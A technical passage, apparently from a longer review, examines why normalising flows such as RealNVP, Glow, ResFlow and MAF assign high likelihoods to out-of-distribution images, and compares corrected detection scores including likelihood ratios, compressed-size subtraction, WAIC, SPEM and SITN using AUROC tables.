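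The formula also predicts that low-contrast images get high densities. In a test of this prediction, moving every pixel value towards the mid-grey value of 128 raised the densities of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images. The large gap between the densities of ImageNet and SVHN under the Glow trained on ImageNet also fits the formula, since ImageNet has the highest variance of the datasets compared and SVHN the lowest.

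However, the derivation treats the pixels as uncorrelated, which can change the sign of the answer. Suppose the training data are pairs of neighbouring pixels with variance 1 and correlation 0.95, and the OOD data are uncorrelated pairs with variance 0.5. A Gaussian that ignored the correlation would give the OOD data an average log-likelihood 0.5 nats higher than that of the training data. A Gaussian that includes the correlation makes the OOD average 4.1 nats lower, because the two pixels nearly always have similar values in the training data and often don't in the OOD data. The full-covariance Gaussian that Just and Ghosal fitted to CIFAR-10 could separate SVHN perfectly for the same reason.

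Variance alone also gives too small a gap. If CIFAR-10's pixels were independent Gaussians with the measured variances, SVHN's average log-density would be about 270 nats higher than CIFAR-10's, whereas the gap with the ordinary Glow was about 2,290 nats. The greying test doesn't show how much correlation matters, because greying moves an image towards the peak of any Gaussian centred on grey, whether or not the Gaussian has correlated pixels. Nalisnick and colleagues call the expansion a crude approximation and limit the final formula to flows without scaling.

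### Predicting hidden pixels from their neighbours

In 2020 Kirichenko and colleagues looked inside the coupling layers. A layer of RealNVP hides part of the image, $x_{\text{change}}$, and feeds the visible part to an inner network, which outputs a shift $t$ and a log-scale $s$. The layer then computes

$$y_{\text{change}} = (x_{\text{change}} + t)\exp(s)$$

and adds the sum of the $s$ values to the log-density. As in a MAF, accurate prediction earns a high density, which here means that $-t$ is close to the hidden pixels and $s$ is large.

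RealNVP's usual mask is a checkerboard, so every hidden pixel away from the border has four visible neighbours. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small RealNVP with two coupling layers on FashionMNIST and plotted its predictions. The inner networks also predicted the hidden pixels of MNIST digits well, although they were not trained on digits. The values of $s$ were largest in the background and in large patches of one colour, where prediction is easy. RealNVP and Glow also use masks that hide whole channels. These come after a step that turns one image into several coarser copies, so the networks still predict pixels from their neighbours.

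Their next experiment used horizontal masks, which hide the bottom half of the image in one layer and the top half in the next. In a three-layer flow trained on FashionMNIST, the first layer predicted the bottom half of a digit poorly, as expected, but the second and third layers predicted their hidden halves almost perfectly. A network trained only on clothes can't infer half a digit from the other half, so the first layer must have encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, where the second layer could use it. Kirichenko and colleagues call this coupling layer co-adaptation.

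Two independent standard normal numbers, $a$ and $b$, are enough to reproduce the effect:

1. The first layer replaces $b$ with $b' = b + 100a$, which doesn't change volumes.
2. The second layer predicts $a$ as $b'/100$. The error is only $-b/100$, so the layer can multiply it by 100, which adds $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats.
3. $b'$ now has a standard deviation of about 100, so the third layer has to shrink it by a factor of 100, which subtracts 4.6 nats.

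The second layer predicts almost perfectly, but the total density is no higher than before. Accurate predictions in a middle layer are therefore weak evidence that the flow assigns an image a high overall density. Retraining the flow with this route blocked is a better test.

### Changing the mask and the inner network

Kirichenko and colleagues compared three masks in RealNVPs with eight coupling layers each. They used the checkerboard mask, the horizontal mask, and a cycle mask, which divides the image into quadrants and predicts each from the previous one. With the cycle mask, information about a quadrant must pass through several layers before it can help predict that quadrant.

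Separately, they inserted a bottleneck of two fully connected layers into the inner networks. These layers compress the signal to $l$ numbers and then expand it. If $l$ is small, the network can't copy its input to its output. They tried $l$ values of 10, 50 and 100 for FashionMNIST, and 30, 80 and 150 for CelebA.

| Version of RealNVP | Trained on FashionMNIST, MNIST as OOD | Trained on CelebA, SVHN as OOD |
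|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard mask | MNIST higher | SVHN higher |
| Horizontal mask | MNIST higher, but by less | SVHN higher, but by less |
| Cycle mask | FashionMNIST higher on average | SVHN slightly higher |
| Bottleneck | FashionMNIST higher, most clearly at 10 and 50 | SVHN slightly higher |

Their standard RealNVPs had AUROCs of 0.11 on FashionMNIST against MNIST and 0.06 on CelebA against SVHN, so these are large improvements. But on CelebA, no version gave the faces a higher average density than the house numbers. They reported the new versions' results as histograms, without AUROCs.

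The bottleneck gives the cleanest evidence. As $l$ shrank, the density of MNIST fell but the density of FashionMNIST stayed the same, so a worse fit can't explain the improvement. With $l = 10$, the inner networks could no longer predict the hidden pixels of a digit, and in the middle layers their outputs for a digit looked like clothes. The cycle mask is harder to interpret because it weakens the flow as well as blocking the exchange of information. Each layer transforms a quarter of the image instead of half, so a flow with eight layers transforms each pixel twice instead of four times.

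These experiments show that the way RealNVP predicts pixels is one cause of its inversion on FashionMNIST, but they don't explain most of the CelebA result. *InFlow* (2021) later added an attention mechanism to a flow and reported more success on faces, with much higher log-densities for CelebA than for any of the OOD datasets it tested.

### Training against a second dataset

A flow might also fail because it cannot tell two datasets apart. To rule this out, Kirichenko and colleagues trained RealNVP to raise the density of one dataset and lower that of another. They stopped lowering an image's density once its log-density fell below −100,000 for colour images or −30,000 for greyscale ones. The flow separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN, CIFAR-10 from CelebA and FashionMNIST from MNIST, each by a wide gap.

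After training against CelebA, the flow still gave SVHN about the same density as CIFAR-10, and after training against SVHN, it still gave CelebA about the same density as CIFAR-10. So RealNVP can separate these datasets when trained to, but lowering the density of one kind of unfamiliar image doesn't lower it for unfamiliar images in general.

A more varied second dataset may do better. Kirichenko and colleagues describe an experiment by Hendrycks and colleagues, who trained a PixelCNN to assign higher density to CIFAR-10 and lower density to 80 Million Tiny Images. The trained model assigned higher density to CIFAR-10 than to any of the other benchmark datasets. PixelCNN is an autoregressive model, so this experiment differs from the earlier one in the type of model as well as in the second dataset.

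In a related test, Kirichenko and colleagues took a RealNVP trained on CelebA, mapped house numbers and CIFAR-10 images to noise, and redrew the noise for a 10 by 10 square in the middle. When they ran the flow backwards, a face appeared in the square and the rest of each image was almost unchanged. The flow had learned to generate faces, but it still didn't give house numbers a low density.

### Images of controlled complexity

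Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, kept the flows fixed and altered the images. They defined an image's complexity as the length of its JPEG2000 file divided by the number of pixel values, and made two series of images that ran from simple to complex:

- **Pooled noise.** They averaged random colour noise over blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 pixels a side and enlarged the result to 32 by 32. A block of 32 gives an image of a single colour.
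- **Altered photographs.** They took 1,024 CIFAR-10 test images and either averaged them over blocks, which makes them simpler, or added small patches of weak noise, which makes them more complex.

They tested five flows trained on CIFAR-10: Glow, the constant-volume Glow, ResFlow, its predecessor iResNet, and the integer discrete flow (IDF), which maps whole numbers to whole numbers and has a volume term of zero. In all ten combinations of flow and series, the latent term rose as the images became simpler. The volume term also rose in the three flows where it can vary.

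This explains why removing the volume term changed so little for Nalisnick and colleagues. A flow that can adjust its scale gives simple images a higher density partly through the volume term, while a flow that can't does so entirely through the latent term. Osada and colleagues found that the latent term responded least to complexity in Glow, more in iResNet and ResFlow, which limit how far the flow can stretch space, and most in the two flows with a fixed volume term. How the density divides between the two terms depends on the architecture, but in every flow the total was higher for simpler images.

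A typicality test on the noise has the same difficulty. The noise for a CIFAR-10 image should lie about 55.4 from the origin, and in Osada and colleagues' Glow model, the noise for SVHN images also lay at about that distance. They think this is a coincidence, because the unfamiliarity of SVHN's house numbers moves their noise away from the origin and their simplicity moves it back by a similar amount. The noise for simpler images, such as heavily pooled noise images, was closer to the origin than the noise for CIFAR-10.

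Their theoretical explanation is weaker than their measurements. They derive an inequality relating the complexity of an image, how strongly the flow stretches space near it, and how concentrated the noise is around the point the image maps to. For a simple image, either the stretching or the concentration has to be large. Since more stretching is enough to satisfy the inequality, the inequality doesn't imply that simple images map close to the origin.

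The experiment also changes contrast. Averaging random noise over blocks of 16 by 16 pixels cuts its standard deviation from about 74 grey levels to about 5, so unless the contrast is restored, the simple images are also nearly grey, and the second-order approximation predicts high densities for them too. A black image separates the two explanations, because it has a very high density under the FashionMNIST Glow of Nalisnick and colleagues. Black is at the end of the pixel range, not near the average, so low variance around the mean can't explain that density. But a black image is very easy to predict, which fits the complexity explanation.

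Other kinds of flow show the same pattern. In *Multi-Resolution Continuous Normalizing Flows* (2021), flows trained on CIFAR-10 gave constant images the highest densities and random pixels the lowest, although these flows have no coupling layers. *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Cao, Lu and Svendsen, 2026) reports inversion in continuous flows for speech synthesis, and also attributes it to density depending more on low-level structure than on meaning.

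### How much of this applies to MAF

A MAF layer does the same arithmetic as a coupling layer, with $\mu = -t$ and $\alpha = -s$, but its predictions use different neighbours. If the pixels are in reading order, one layer can use the neighbours above and to the left, and the next layer, which runs in reverse, can use those below and to the right. A coupling layer with a checkerboard mask can use all four at once. The layers of a MAF could also pass information to one another. In the example with $a$ and $b$, the first two steps are a two-layer MAF whose first layer processes $a$ before $b$ and whose second layer processes $b$ before $a$.

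Kirichenko and colleagues tested only RealNVP and Glow, but they conjecture that many of their conclusions extend to other flows, including MAF. Later writers have been less careful. In 2025, Li and colleagues wrote that normalising flows in general detect OOD images poorly because they focus on low-level pixel correlations.

The closest evidence comes from PixelCNN++, which Osada and colleagues, following Nielsen and Winther, treat as a single-layer autoregressive flow. It assigned higher log-density to simpler images, much as the flows with a fixed volume term did. PixelCNN++ has no coupling layers, and its single layer has no earlier layer to pass it hidden information. Osada and colleagues therefore take the result as evidence against explanations based on the architecture of flows. It does rule out co-adaptation as a necessary cause, but prediction from neighbouring pixels could still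 be a cause, because PixelCNN++ also predicts pixels from their neighbours.

Their published AUROCs for PixelCNN++ were probably computed from scores with the wrong sign. The plain log-density has a reported AUROC of 0.83 for a model trained on CIFAR-10 with SVHN as OOD, 0.02 when the datasets are swapped, and 1.0 on single-colour images. A model that favours simple images should produce the opposite of the last two results. If the sign is wrong, the AUROC against SVHN is 0.17 and the model shows the usual inversion.

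Unlike the original MAF, PixelCNN++ uses convolutional networks, as RealNVP does, so a rule for filling in a pixel from its neighbours applies everywhere in the image. A dense MAF has separate weights for every position. If a pixel is nearly always black in FashionMNIST, training gives the network few examples of any other value there, so a digit with a stroke through that pixel would get a low density. A small dense network also resembles a bottleneck, because all the information must pass through a limited number of hidden units.

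This explanation would fit the AUROC of 0.918 that Just and Ghosal measured for a five-layer MAF on FashionMNIST against MNIST. It would also fit the lower score with ten layers, because more layers give more opportunities to pass information along. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time in a MAF, so the explanation is a guess. If it is right, TarFlow would be more prone to inversion than the original MAF, because a Transformer also shares its weights across positions.

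### Data whose true density is known

The true density of photographs is unknown, so nobody can tell whether a high density estimate is an error. De Bruin (2024) avoided this problem in his Delft University of Technology master's thesis, *A Step Towards Understanding Normalizing Flows and their Likelihood Behavior*, by fitting a plain coupling flow to samples from correlated Gaussians with 10, 20, 50 and 100 dimensions. He then compared the flow's log-densities with the true ones on nearly 300 test distributions, using a million samples for each estimate.

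The flow was very accurate on new samples from the training distribution. It also performed well when de Bruin stretched or shrank the distribution around its mean, but not when he shifted the mean. With 20 dimensions and a shift of 0.25 in every coordinate, the flow overestimated the log-densities so badly that its values no longer overlapped with the true ones. One likely reason is that a correlated Gaussian is very thin in some directions, so a small shift can move the data far outside it, to places where the flow had no training samples. When de Bruin also shrank the shifted distribution to three quarters of its width, the flow's log-densities for the resulting data completely overlapped with those for the training distribution.

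He obtained similar results with outliers that had an entirely different mean and covariance. Their true densities were far below those of the training data, but the flow gave the two groups heavily overlapping densities, and with 100 dimensions it scored the outliers slightly higher. For 50 dimensions, he set upper and lower density limits that accepted 97.5% of in-distribution samples. These limits caught an average of 98% of the outliers, and never less than 96%, when applied to the true density, but the flow's density did poorly. On a milder test, with a little noise and a small random shift, the true density caught 38% of the altered samples and the flow caught 2%.

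In this setting the true density detects out-of-distribution inputs and the flow's estimate doesn't, so estimation error is the cause of the failure. Zhang and colleagues propose the same mechanism for photographs, although in their own test with a known density, the less accurate Glow was the slightly better detector. De Bruin suspects that co-adaptation between layers is responsible, but he didn't test this by changing the layers. A single MAF layer can represent any Gaussian exactly, by making each variable's conditional mean linear in the earlier variables and its conditional standard deviation constant. The thesis doesn't address whether a trained MAF would find that solution and keep to it far from the data.

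Flows seem to have less trouble with real data that have few dimensions. Kirichenko and colleagues trained RealNVP on one class from each of two particle physics datasets, with 15 and 50 features, and it detected the other class with AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.88. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, extended this to 47 tabular datasets. A NICE flow had the best average AUROC, 0.858, compared with 0.836 for the best of 13 other methods.

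Kim and colleagues attribute the difference between tabular data and images to tabular data's fewer dimensions and weaker correlations between features. They also count a flow as failing only if most other methods do clearly better on the same data. The flow's AUROC on the yeast dataset was below 0.5, but they don't count this as a failure because most of the other methods also scored below 0.5. De Bruin's flow failed on data with 100 or fewer dimensions, so having few dimensions is not enough to prevent failure. His Gaussians were correlated, so weak correlations may still be what keeps flows from failing on tabular data.

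## Trials of scores that correct the density

Flows give high densities to images that are easy to predict, whatever the images show. Researchers have tried to remove this effect by combining the density with a second measure, such as another model's density or the size of the image file after compression. Most of these corrections do much better than the plain density at telling SVHN's house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs, but several do worse on pairs of datasets where the plain density already worked.

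### Dividing by a background density

In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) treat an image as a background $x_B$ plus an object $x_S$, and assume the two are independent. The density is then $p(x_B)\,p(x_S)$, and the background can dominate it. In a PixelCNN++ trained on FashionMNIST, an image's log-density had a correlation of 0.85 with its share of black pixels.

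To cancel the background, they train a second model $p_0$ on corrupted copies of the training images, usually replacing 10% to 20% of the pixels at random. The score is

$$\ln p(x) - \ln p_0(x)$$

and a low value marks an image as OOD. The corruption should destroy the object but preserve the general statistics of the background. If both models fit the background equally well, its contribution cancels. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, this is also the best possible test when the OOD images come from $p_0$, so the method amounts to a new guess about what unfamiliar images look like.

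The AUROC rose from 0.089 to 0.994 on FashionMNIST against MNIST, and from 0.095 to 0.930 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. On short DNA sequences, where the task was to detect bacteria discovered after those in the training data, it rose less, from 0.626 to 0.755. Ren and colleagues chose the settings using OOD data other than the test sets, such as grey versions of CIFAR-10 images for the SVHN test.

They did not test image pairs on which the plain density works. Kim and Yoon did in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, using ResFlow and a fixed corruption rate of 20%. The ratio again helped on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, raising the AUROC from 0.026 to 0.851, but with MNIST as the training set and FashionMNIST as OOD, it cut the AUROC from 0.979 to 0.087. Tuning the corruption rate might have helped, but a user would need to know what to tune it for. *Uncertainty in Machine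 Learning* (2026) similarly objects that users have to work out the background statistics of their data and train a model of them.

Schirrmeister and colleagues trained $p_0$ on 80 Million Tiny Images instead of on corrupted images. Glows trained on different colour datasets ranked images almost identically (rank correlations above 0.96), so dividing by a general model's density should leave what is specific to the training set. The table gives AUROCs for a Glow with different corrections. The correction in the last column uses compressed file size, which the next part explains.

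| Trained on | OOD | Plain density | Ratio to a general Glow | Ratio to a general PixelCNN++ | PNG size subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.088 | 0.939 | 0.166 | 0.754 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.517 | 0.668 | 0.534 | 0.573 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.492 | 0.528 | 0.542 | 0.441 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.983 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.744 |
| Mean of nine pairs | | 0.613 | 0.857 | 0.532 | 0.730 |

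The two models in the ratio need to be of the same type. PixelCNN++ fits the CIFAR photographs much better than Glow does but has a smaller advantage on SVHN, so a ratio between them partly measures the difference between the architectures. Even with models of the same type, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 remain hard to separate.

The choice of general dataset also affects detection. On brain scans, with one type of scan as the training data and three others as OOD, the AUROC was 0.533 for the plain density and 0.683 for the ratio to the Tiny Images model. The ratio's AUROC reached 0.783 when the general model was trained on all four types, but that training data included the types the model was supposed to help detect.

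Schirrmeister and colleagues also found a correction that needs no second model. Glow processes an image at three scales and outputs part of its noise after each one. Scoring images by only the last and coarsest scale's contribution to the log-density raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN to 0.929, but the AUROC against CIFAR-100 was only 0.600.

### Subtracting the size of the compressed file

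A lossless compressor can stand in for the general model. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, define the score

$$S(x) = -\frac{\log_2 p(x)}{D} - L(x)$$

where $L(x)$ is the size of the compressed image in bits per dimension. A high score marks an image as OOD. A compressor that needs $L$ bits per dimension implicitly gives the image a probability of $2^{-DL}$, so $S$ is a likelihood ratio between the compressor and the trained model.

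A PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 2.21 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 test images and 1.19 on SVHN. Suppose a compressor uses 4.2 bits per dimension for a typical photograph and 2.7 for a typical house number (invented figures). Subtracting the compressor's figure from the model's gives a score of 2.21 − 4.2 = −1.99 for the photograph and 1.19 − 2.7 = −1.51 for the house number. The house number now looks more suspect because its score is higher, even though the model also assigns it a higher density.

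For a model trained on SVHN, subtracting the PNG size from the same compressor lowers the photograph's score by 1.5 bits per dimension more than the house number's. The model therefore detects photographs only if it uses at least that many more bits per dimension to encode them than it uses for house numbers. This explains why the subtraction lowered the AUROC from 0.983 to 0.744 in the table above.

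The choice of compressor also makes a big difference. For a Glow trained on FashionMNIST, with MNIST as OOD, Serrà and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.841 with PNG, 0.493 with JPEG2000 and 0.997 with FLIF, a newer format. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, JPEG2000 was the best of the three, at 0.974. Their in-distribution scores came from training images, which inflates the results. The same score separated CIFAR-10's test images from its training images with an AUROC of 0.618, when the value should have been near 0.5.

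PNG size alone can detect SVHN images as OOD against CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 0.923 when smaller files are treated as OOD (the reverse of the 0.077 obtained when larger files are). A good result on this pair may therefore show only that SVHN images are simpler than CIFAR-10 images.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, trained five models from different starting weights and used a score based on the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion (WAIC):

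$$\mathrm{WAIC}(x) = \operatorname{mean}_k\left[\ln p_k(x)\right] - \operatorname{var}_k\left[\ln p_k(x)\right]$$

where $k$ runs over the models. The models should agree on images like their training data, and disagree elsewhere because nothing in training fixed their densities there. For Glows trained on CIFAR-10, the published AUROCs were 1.000 against SVHN and 0.997 against CelebA.

Nalisnick and colleagues had found that averaging five Glows barely changed the inversion, so the score must correct it mainly through the variance. The variance can be large enough to do this because it is in squared nats. If the five log-densities for an image have a standard deviation of 50 nats, the variance lowers the score by 2,500, which is more than the gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10 in Nalisnick and colleagues' Glow. The choice of unit can also change the ranking of images, because switching from nats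 to bits multiplies the mean by 1.44 and the variance by 2.08.

Choi and colleagues were themselves puzzled by the results. When they fitted ten Gaussians to samples from a Gaussian, WAIC was highest at the centre. In high dimensions samples almost never fall there, so WAIC should miss OOD images that a flow maps close to the origin.

Later tests did not reproduce the success. Ren and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.221 with five PixelCNN++ models on FashionMNIST against MNIST, which was better than the plain density's 0.089 but still worse than chance. Bomatter and colleagues got 0.332 with five continuous flows on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The variances for the two datasets overlapped heavily, possibly because the training method for these flows gives more stable densities than Glow's does.

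### Typicality, several statistics and local dimension

The typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues flags log-densities that are unusually high as well as unusually low. For a batch of $M$ images, the score is

$$\left| -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \ln p(x_m) - \hat H \right|$$

where $\hat H$ is the average of $-\ln p(x)$ over the training images.

The test needs a batch because the log-densities of photographs vary so much. Suppose two datasets have mean log-densities 2,000 nats apart, and each has a standard deviation of 2,000 nats. It is then hard to tell from one image's log-density which dataset it came from. The average over 25 images has a standard deviation of 400 nats, so the gap is five standard deviations. But all 25 images must come from the same source, and a classifier's inputs seldom arrive grouped by source.

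On single images, the results depend heavily on the flow. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, Kim and Yoon measured 0.887 with ResFlow and 0.493 with Glow. Bomatter and colleagues found that the images the test ranked as most suspect on this pair were mostly simple CIFAR-10 photographs with plain backgrounds.

*Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, by Morningstar and colleagues, uses several statistics $T_j$. For flows, these are the log-density, the latent term and the volume term. The score is

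$$\sum_j \ln \hat f_j\!\left(T_j(x)\right)$$

where $\hat f_j$ is a one-dimensional density fitted to the statistic's values on the training images. If an image's latent term is 1,000 nats too low and its volume term 1,000 nats too high, its total density looks normal but this score can still catch it. However, all three statistics vary with complexity, so the method flags many of the same simple CIFAR-10 images as the typicality test.

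Osada and colleagues use a mixture of Gaussians to combine the latent term with compressed size. When Kim and Yoon reran the method with ResFlow trained on CIFAR-10, it scored 0.892 against SVHN but 0.405 against CelebA, where the plain density scored 0.635.

Kamkari and colleagues pair the density with the local intrinsic dimension $d(x)$, roughly the number of directions in which an image can vary and remain plausible to the model. One estimates it by counting the singular values of the Jacobian $\partial x/\partial u$ that exceed a cutoff. The detector accepts an image only if

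$$\ln p(x) > a \quad \text{and} \quad d(x) > b$$

for chosen thresholds $a$ and $b$. In their example with two Gaussians, a threshold on $d$ between one and two would reject the small, dense one. The rule still accepts an OOD image whose density and dimension are both high. It is also expensive, since the full Jacobian of a 32 by 32 colour image has 9.4 million entries, and Bomatter and colleagues consider the computation prohibitive for modern continuous flows. Neither they nor Kim and Yoon included this method in their comparisons.

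### Adding noise according to feature similarity

Kim and Yoon based their method on a preliminary test in which adding Gaussian noise only to the SVHN images removed the inversion. With Glows trained on CIFAR-10 and CelebA, the AUROC was close to 1 when the noise's standard deviation exceeded about 0.01 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, or 2.6 grey levels.

So little noise is enough because a model's average code length for noisy images is at least their entropy, which is at least the entropy of the noise. Gaussian noise of this size has an entropy of $\log_2(2.56\sqrt{2\pi e}) \approx 3.4$ bits per dimension, and clean CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.46 in Nalisnick and colleagues' Glow. The noise therefore brings any kind of image to about the density of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph or below. It would lower the density of CIFAR-10 images too, so the test depends on knowing in advance which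 images are OOD.

A real detector doesn't know this, so Kim and Yoon used a pretrained network to decide how much noise to add. They call the method Semantic Proportional Entropy Manipulation (SPEM):

1. Run the training images through ResNet-152, a classifier pretrained on ImageNet, clip unusually large feature values and store the results.
2. For a new image, find $\lambda$, the highest cosine similarity between its features and any stored ones.
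3. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $(1-\lambda)\alpha$ to the image, where $\alpha$ is 0.4 for ResFlow and 0.3 for Glow.
4. Score the noisy image by its log-density under the flow.

With $\alpha = 0.4$, an image with $\lambda = 0.95$ gets noise of 0.02 and one with $\lambda = 0.80$ gets 0.08. The entropy of the noise alone is 4.4 bits per dimension for the first and 6.4 for the second. Over 3,072 values, the difference is about 4,260 nats, almost twice the gap by which Glow scored SVHN above CIFAR-10. Modest differences in similarity can therefore override the flow's original ranking.

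Kim and Yoon also tested a variant that discards the image and gives the flow only the noise, with $\alpha = 0.1$. The table gives AUROCs for ResFlow on the six pairs where the plain density scored below 0.9.

| Trained on | OOD | Plain density | SPEM | Noise alone | Similarity $\lambda$ alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.026 | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.028 | 0.936 | 0.946 | 0.953 |
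| CelebA | SVHN | 0.016 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.635 | 0.983 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.880 | 0.921 | 0.944 | 0.945 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.582 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On the other four pairs, the plain density scored at least 0.978 and the other three methods scored above 0.998. SPEM had the highest or joint-highest AUROC of the flow-based scores on most pairs, but the others had no access to ImageNet features. Kim and Yoon accept that the fair comparison is with the plain density of the same flow.

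The last column suggests that the flow contributes very little. Similarity without the flow matches or beats SPEM on nine of the ten pairs, and Kim and Yoon do not claim that SPEM is better.

In the variant with noise alone, the flow never receives the image, so all its information about the image comes from $\lambda$, through the size of the noise. The standard deviation of the 3,072 noise values would estimate that size to within about 1.3%, without a flow. Kim and Yoon conclude that entropy rather than meaning determines a flow's likelihoods. This is a reasonable conclusion about flows, but it also means that the detection comes from ResNet-152. With Glow on CIFAR-100 against SVHN, discarding the image raised the AUROC from 0.866 to 0.934.

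Changing only the feature extractor also changes SPEM's results. On FashionMNIST against MNIST with ResFlow, it scored 0.964 with ResNet-50, 0.862 with ResNet-101 and 0.921 with ResNet-152.

To show that the flow contributes to SPEM, Kim and Yoon replaced the real similarities with random numbers that separated the datasets with an AUROC of only about 0.76. For a ResFlow trained on SVHN, SPEM then scored between 0.785 and 0.819 on three OOD datasets. The improvement over 0.76 must come from the flow, because the random numbers were unrelated to the images. But ResFlow's density alone scored at least 0.995 on the same three pairs, so combining it with the random numbers made detection much worse.

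The test on distorted MNIST digits is more realistic. SPEM did slightly better than similarity alone on most distortions that change how random an image looks, such as brightness changes (0.992 against 0.983). It did slightly worse on rescaled digits (0.768 against 0.788), and neither method detected rotated digits well. The flow may help a little when the features are weak, but on the ten main pairs nearly all of the detection performance comes from the feature extractor.

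### Testing the noise itself

Bomatter and colleagues discard the density and test whether the noise that an image maps to looks like independent standard normal draws. Their method, Signal in the Noise (SITN), checks two properties of the $D$ noise values for a single image.

The first is whether they follow a bell curve. If $q_i$ is the probability that a standard normal number falls below the $i$-th smallest value, the Anderson–Darling statistic is

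$$A = -D - \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} (2i-1)\,\ln\!\left[q_i\,(1-q_{D+1-i})\right]$$

which is large when the mean, the spread or the shape is wrong. The second is whether neighbouring values are unrelated. SITN computes the strength of each frequency in the noise and divides the standard deviation of these strengths by their mean. The result should be close to 1 for independent values, and rises when there is a regular pattern such as a checkerboard.

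SITN converts each of its two statistics to a quantile among held-out in-distribution images and takes the larger quantile. If the statistics were independent, a threshold of 0.95 on this maximum would flag 9.75% of in-distribution images ($1 - 0.95^2 = 0.0975$) rather than 5%. Bomatter and colleagues therefore use a second set of held-out images to set the threshold for the desired false positive rate.

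The comparison of SITN with other scores used the same continuous flows and test images, except that WAIC required five flows. These are the AUROCs.

| Trained on | OOD | Plain density | PNG size subtracted | WAIC | Typicality | Several statistics | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.782 | 0.332 | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.615 | 0.450 | 0.421 | 0.432 | 0.671 |
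| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.729 | 0.745 | 0.954 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.884 | 0.736 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.224 | 0.609 | 0.688 | 0.717 | 0.910 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.077 | 0.449 | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.986 |

SITN was best on five of the six pairs and nearly tied on the other. Subtracting PNG size and using WAIC each made detection worse on four pairs. SITN also had the highest average AUROC over 19 kinds of distortion of CIFAR-10 images, at 0.85, compared with 0.78 for several statistics, 0.69 for typicality and 0.59 for the plain density. Its weakest result was 0.60, on images with altered contrast.

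The score of 0.671 against CelebA may be better than it looks, because this pair is sensitive to image preparation. Bomatter and colleagues shrank the faces. They cite another detector whose AUROC was 0.999 when its makers enlarged the CIFAR-10 images, which made them blurry and easy to spot, but 0.502 when its makers shrank the faces instead. Bomatter and colleagues did not test CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the pair on which the likelihood ratios performed poorly.

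SITN's first statistic is known to flag some ordinary photographs, because large areas of plain background remain visible in the noise even for CIFAR-10 images. SITN's success also depends on the particular flow that training finds, which is a gap in the theory. Rotating all the noise vectors in the same way gives another flow with exactly the same densities, because a Gaussian has the same density in every direction. But a rotation can turn a list of identical values into one that looks random, so SITN can flag different images with two equally accurate flows. The evidence for SITN comes from one architecture and three datasets.

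Cao and colleagues also look beyond the density, using the velocities along a continuous flow's path to detect mispronounced speech.

### Requirements and use with MAF

All these methods need a trained flow or similar model and in-distribution images, but most need something else as well.

| Score | Additional requirement |
|---|---|
| Ratio to a background model | A second model, and usually some OOD images for tuning |
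| Ratio to a general image model | A large outside dataset and a second model of the same type |
| Last scale only | A flow with several scales |
| Compressed size | A suitable lossless compressor |
| WAIC | An ensemble, usually of five models |
| Typicality | A batch from a single source, to work well |
| Several statistics | None, or a compressor in Osada and colleagues' version |
| Local intrinsic dimension | The full Jacobian for each image |
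| SPEM | A feature extractor pretrained on outside data |
| SITN | Held-out in-distribution images for calibration |

The results above come from PixelCNN++, Glow, ResFlow and continuous flows. Choi and colleagues used MAF layers in their experiments on greyscale images, but only to model the compressed codes inside a variational autoencoder, so they did not test a corrected MAF density on pixels in these experiments. They saw no significant difference between the MAF layers and a simpler model of the codes.

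Several of the scores would be easy to try with a MAF. It computes all its noise values in one pass, so SITN's statistics would take almost no extra computation. But a badly fitting MAF would give non-normal noise even for familiar images. Calibration could keep the false positive rate down, but the detector would then miss more OOD images. The likelihood ratios need a second MAF, but they give the same ranking in logit space and pixel space because the change of coordinates cancels. The score that subtracts compressed size requires converting the density back to pixel space first.

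SPEM would need the images to be prepared differently. Kim and Yoon do not clip the noisy pixels, which can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. The logit transform that Papamakarios and colleagues used for MAF becomes undefined a short distance outside that range, so some noisy images would have no density.

Correcting the density could also hurt detection. The MAFs of Just and Ghosal already separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN perfectly, so that pair had no inversion to correct. Subtracting the PNG size made detection much worse for the SVHN-trained Glow and continuous flow, whose uncorrected densities had worked well.

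## Tests on the features of a classifier

Kim and Yoon's similarity scores, computed from a ResNet-152 classifier's features, separated most pairs of image datasets almost perfectly without a flow. Perhaps a density model would also do better on such features than on pixels. To build a detector this way, an engineer would:

1. Train an image classifier and freeze its weights.
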